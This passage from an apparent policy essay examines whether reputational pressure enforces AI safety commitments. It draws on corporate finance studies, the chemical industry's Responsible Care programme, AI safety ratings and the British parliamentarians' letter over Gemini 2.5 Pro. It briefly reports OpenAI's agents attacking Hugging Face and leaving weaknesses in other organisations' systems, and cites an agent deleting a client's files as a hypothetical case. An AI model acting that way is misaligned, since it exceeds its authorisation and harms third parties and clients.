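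**Abatement** can cost far more than the penalties. In 2014, a trial judge in a California lead paint case ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The judge could estimate how many homes needed work because lead paint stays on the wall. California would have to identify similar lasting damage for OpenAI to repair, such as weaknesses OpenAI's agents had left in other organisations' systems, or persuade the court that the testing programme is itself the continuing nuisance.

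## Reputational sanctions and whether they work

A broken promise can cost a company far more in lost trust than in fines. Researchers have found large losses of this kind when companies cheated their own customers or investors, but little or none when they harmed strangers, as many of the worst AI accidents would.

Reputation punishes a breach in four steps:

1. People outside the subunit learn of the breach.
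2. They attribute it to the right subunit.
3. Somebody the subunit depends on cares, such as a customer, an investor, an employee or a sister unit.
4. That person acts, for example by buying elsewhere, resigning or withholding test results.

### Who takes the blame inside a group

The second step often fails in a corporate group because its units share a brand. The unit in the first section gains $30 million by skipping a safeguard, after counting its own share of the harm. Suppose outsiders learn of 30% of breaches, and each discovered breach costs $500 million in lost business. If customers blame only that unit, it expects to lose $150 million and will keep the commitment. If they blame the brand and its ten units share the loss equally, the unit expects to lose $15 million, so it still gains by skipping the safeguard. The other nine units, which had no part in the breach, expect to lose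 a total of $135 million.

Blame can spread beyond the group too. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. An Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide ran the plant, but the disaster damaged the American parent and the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) notes that one firm's failure often harms the whole industry, which gives each firm a reason to leave the effort to others.

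A little-known subsidiary may have no public reputation to lose, especially if it sells only to its sister companies. It still depends on its cloud supplier, its insurer and the people it wants to hire, so breaching a safety commitment can hurt it if they find out. The parent can also name the responsible unit in its incident reports and charge the lost business to that unit's budget.

### A state's reputation

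Reputation is usually a weaker threat to a state in a federation. Lax enforcement is hard to notice because skipped inspections produce no reports. If a model built in the state later causes harm elsewhere, many people will blame the developer or the national government. When Texas refused the review that an international court had ordered for José Medellín, the United States bore the legal responsibility.

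A state government depends mainly on its own voters, who may gain jobs and tax revenue from AI developers while most of the danger falls on other states. Voters also weigh many issues at once, so a government can survive a breach that most of them dislike. A reputation for light enforcement may even attract developers. Publicity has not obviously hurried the EU governments that are late in appointing AI authorities.

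Outsiders have more influence when they can withhold something the state wants. For example, a neighbour could refuse to accept the state's test results, or a hospital chain could insist on models that a stricter regulator had checked.

### Ratings and trackers

The best-known public rating of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which in July graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

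| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions of the index, four received lower grades the second time and only Meta's grade rose. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, had singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their poor grades in the winter edition. After that bad publicity, Meta's grade improved while DeepSeek's and xAI's fell. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the index's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Those four companies have the four highest grades, so a company can loosen its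 pledges and stay near the top of the ranking if its rivals are worse.

These changes can't show what the companies would have done without the index. The index also grades xAI rather than its owner, SpaceX, and Google DeepMind rather than Alphabet, so a bad grade may put little pressure on the parent company.

Public exposure has had clearer results when it concerned something specific and measurable. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that US mines had fewer injuries once the law made their operators report safety records to investors. It also cites an audit of AI products that led providers to narrow the gaps in their error rates. In 2018, researchers tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii could tell a person's gender from a photograph, and published the results by company. When they repeated the test a few months later,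 all three products made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of them.

Trackers check whether a company did what it promised by the date it set. In May 2025 the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. xAI published one in August, about three months late. The group's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has led to no known penalty. OpenAI could dispute what its safeguards clause meant, which is harder to do with a missed deadline.

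### Staff and customers

Employees have won some of the clearest concessions. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Departing OpenAI staff used to risk losing their vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. When journalists revealed this in May 2024, OpenAI abandoned the practice within a week.

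Staff have this influence because laboratories compete hard for them, but they don't always use it to make their company more cautious. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse a decision by the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

Large customers can set purchasing rules. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices on security grounds. DeepSeek lost those users but has shown no clear sign of improving its safety practices in response.

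A purchasing rule gives a supplier more reason to change if it can win the business back. A hospital chain, for example, could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not published a safety report by the day of release. Such a rule would make the last two steps of reputational punishment much more reliable, because the buyer would have decided in advance what it cared about and what it would do. The rule should apply to the model no matter who sells it, because otherwise the developer could sell it through an affiliate.

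### The Gemini 2.5 Pro complaint

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and described the release as experimental. Its first report, published about three weeks later, did not mention outside testing.

TIME reported that on 29 August a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating international safety pledges. Their open letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now lists 63 parliamentarians. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also covered the letter. One of the parliamentarians listed, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. Another, Baroness Kidron, wanted to know the timeline and who had tested the model.

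Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. But it said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model.

The complaint about timing is weaker than it looks, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for a safety report and don't require a company to give a government the model before release. They do require signatories to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks, and Google left this out of its first report. Google could answer that it supplied the information later, since the commitments set no deadline for that explanation either.

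The parliamentarians had no way to penalise Google, because the commitments were voluntary and no British law made them binding. Investors do not seem to have minded the letter. Alphabet's share price rose about 9% five days later, when a US judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

Google's reporting did improve. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card the same day and said it had given the UK institute early access. The letter may have contributed, but journalists had been criticising the missing report since April, and Google may have had its own reasons. It was still unclear when Google has to publish a new report, as the dispute over Deep Think showed three months later.

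### What investors punish

Economists measure reputational losses by how much a company's market value falls when news of misconduct comes out. They subtract expected fines and compensation and treat the rest as lost reputation, which represents the business the company will lose and the worse terms it will get because people trust it less.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. They also subtracted the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $380 million, of which about $93 million corrects the inflated price, $33 million reflects legal penalties, and $253 million is lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

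Lost reputation is measured as whatever remains after other losses are subtracted, so it can include other kinds of damage, such as managers neglecting the business while they fight a lawsuit. News about American cases also comes out over several years, which makes the losses harder to measure.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided the second problem by studying British enforcement from 2001 to 2011. British regulators then announced a case only once they had decided the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the penalty at the same time. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines. They occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When it had harmed people who did not deal with the company, such as victims of money laundering, the share price did not react.

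Environmental violations show a similar pattern. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of a violation came out, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, leaving a reputational part too small to distinguish from zero. A summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, puts the sample at 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and the average fall in market value at 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and found the same in more recent data.

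The likely reason is that customers and investors protect themselves. People whom a bank has cheated expect it to cheat them again, so they leave or demand better terms. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. This harms fishermen downstream, who were never its customers, while its customers still get the same plating.

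Some customers care about strangers, and others may take pollution as a sign that a company is careless in general. Either group could boycott a particular polluter, but on average the effect has been too small for these studies to detect.

### Whether AI safety breaches fit the pattern

The limited evidence on AI suggests that reputational sanctions work. In February 2023, Google's Bard chatbot gave a wrong answer in a promotional video, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of chatbot failures, treats this as the most significant financial loss among its cases. The error harmed almost nobody, but it made investors doubt the product. Microsoft had presented a rival chatbot the day before, so the error may not explain the whole fall. The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter concerned possible danger to the public, but no comparable fall followed.

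Reputational damage was the most common harm to companies in the *RealHarm* collection, occurring in almost 90% of incidents. In about a fifth of those, the company suffered severe consequences and often had to take the chatbot offline. But the collection includes only failures that became public, so it provides little evidence about breaches that outsiders never hear of.

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the financial filings that the companies involved had made before and after. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. The companies themselves reported fewer than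 2% of the incidents.

In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved in the first incident but not the second. This is indirect evidence of how investors react, since filings show what companies think investors care about.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the pattern too. Its direct victims were another company and that company's customers, and the clearest consequences for OpenAI have been legal, such as California's lawsuit. There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI's own customers left. But OpenAI asked California for a stricter law three months before the state sued, so it was responding to something other than a penalty. It may have wanted to repair its reputation or prevent a harsher law.

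Some AI safety breaches harm customers directly. If an agent deletes a client's files because its developer skipped a test, the client can take its business elsewhere. A laboratory that sells its models as the safest available also has more to lose from any breach, because its customers paid for that safety. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning understandings that no court would enforce. So reputational sanctions should do more to protect customers' data than to prevent the release of a model that could help someone attack a stranger.

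### Responsible Care

After Bhopal, the chemical industry tried to repair its reputation with a shared safety commitment. In 1989 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to join. The programme specified what procedures companies should have but not how far they should cut pollution. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed themselves each year, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled one for failing to comply.

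King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and products. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Once in the programme, members improved no faster than non-members. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, but this gap disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies.

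The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, membership protected companies from pressure that might have made them improve.

Later research is less favourable on pollution, though it suggests that membership reduces accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't. They found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Over the same years, membership seems to have prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. A plausible explanation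 is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and is easily traced to the company, whereas pollution drifts away and is harder to trace.

The association made independent certification compulsory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared 1,460 plants inside and outside the programme between 1995 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, an outside check may add little if it only confirms that a company has the right procedures on paper.

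Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, the AI commitments do not seem to have attracted the worst performers first. Wang and colleagues found that early signatories of the White House commitments, and members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, tended to score higher than other companies on keeping their promises. But the AI commitments share Responsible Care's main weakness, which is that a signatory that fails to comply can lose only its reputation.

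### When publicity helps the law

Publicity is most useful when it reaches someone with legal power. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control of the company. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the head of Google DeepMind, and its signatories had no regulator to appeal to.

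The American nuclear industry's safety institute inspects member companies privately and relies mostly on pressure from their peers. But by the time of King and Lenox's study, it had also twice shown its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King concludes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline members through outside pressure groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

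Publicity cannot replace the law when the evidence is confidential, as with the summaries of internal risks that developers send to California. It also comes too late if the first breach is a catastrophe. And it can discourage honesty, because a company that reports its own incidents may attract more criticism than one that hides them. A law that requires every company to report incidents reduces this problem.

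Fines also have to be larger when a breach causes no reputational loss. The unit in the earlier example has a 30% chance of being caught, so defecting is profitable unless it loses $100 million when caught. If its breach harms customers and the reputational loss is nine times the fine, as in the average British case, a $10 million fine is enough. If the breach harms only third parties and nobody else reacts, the fine has to be the full $100 million. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues therefore argue that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on third parties, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.
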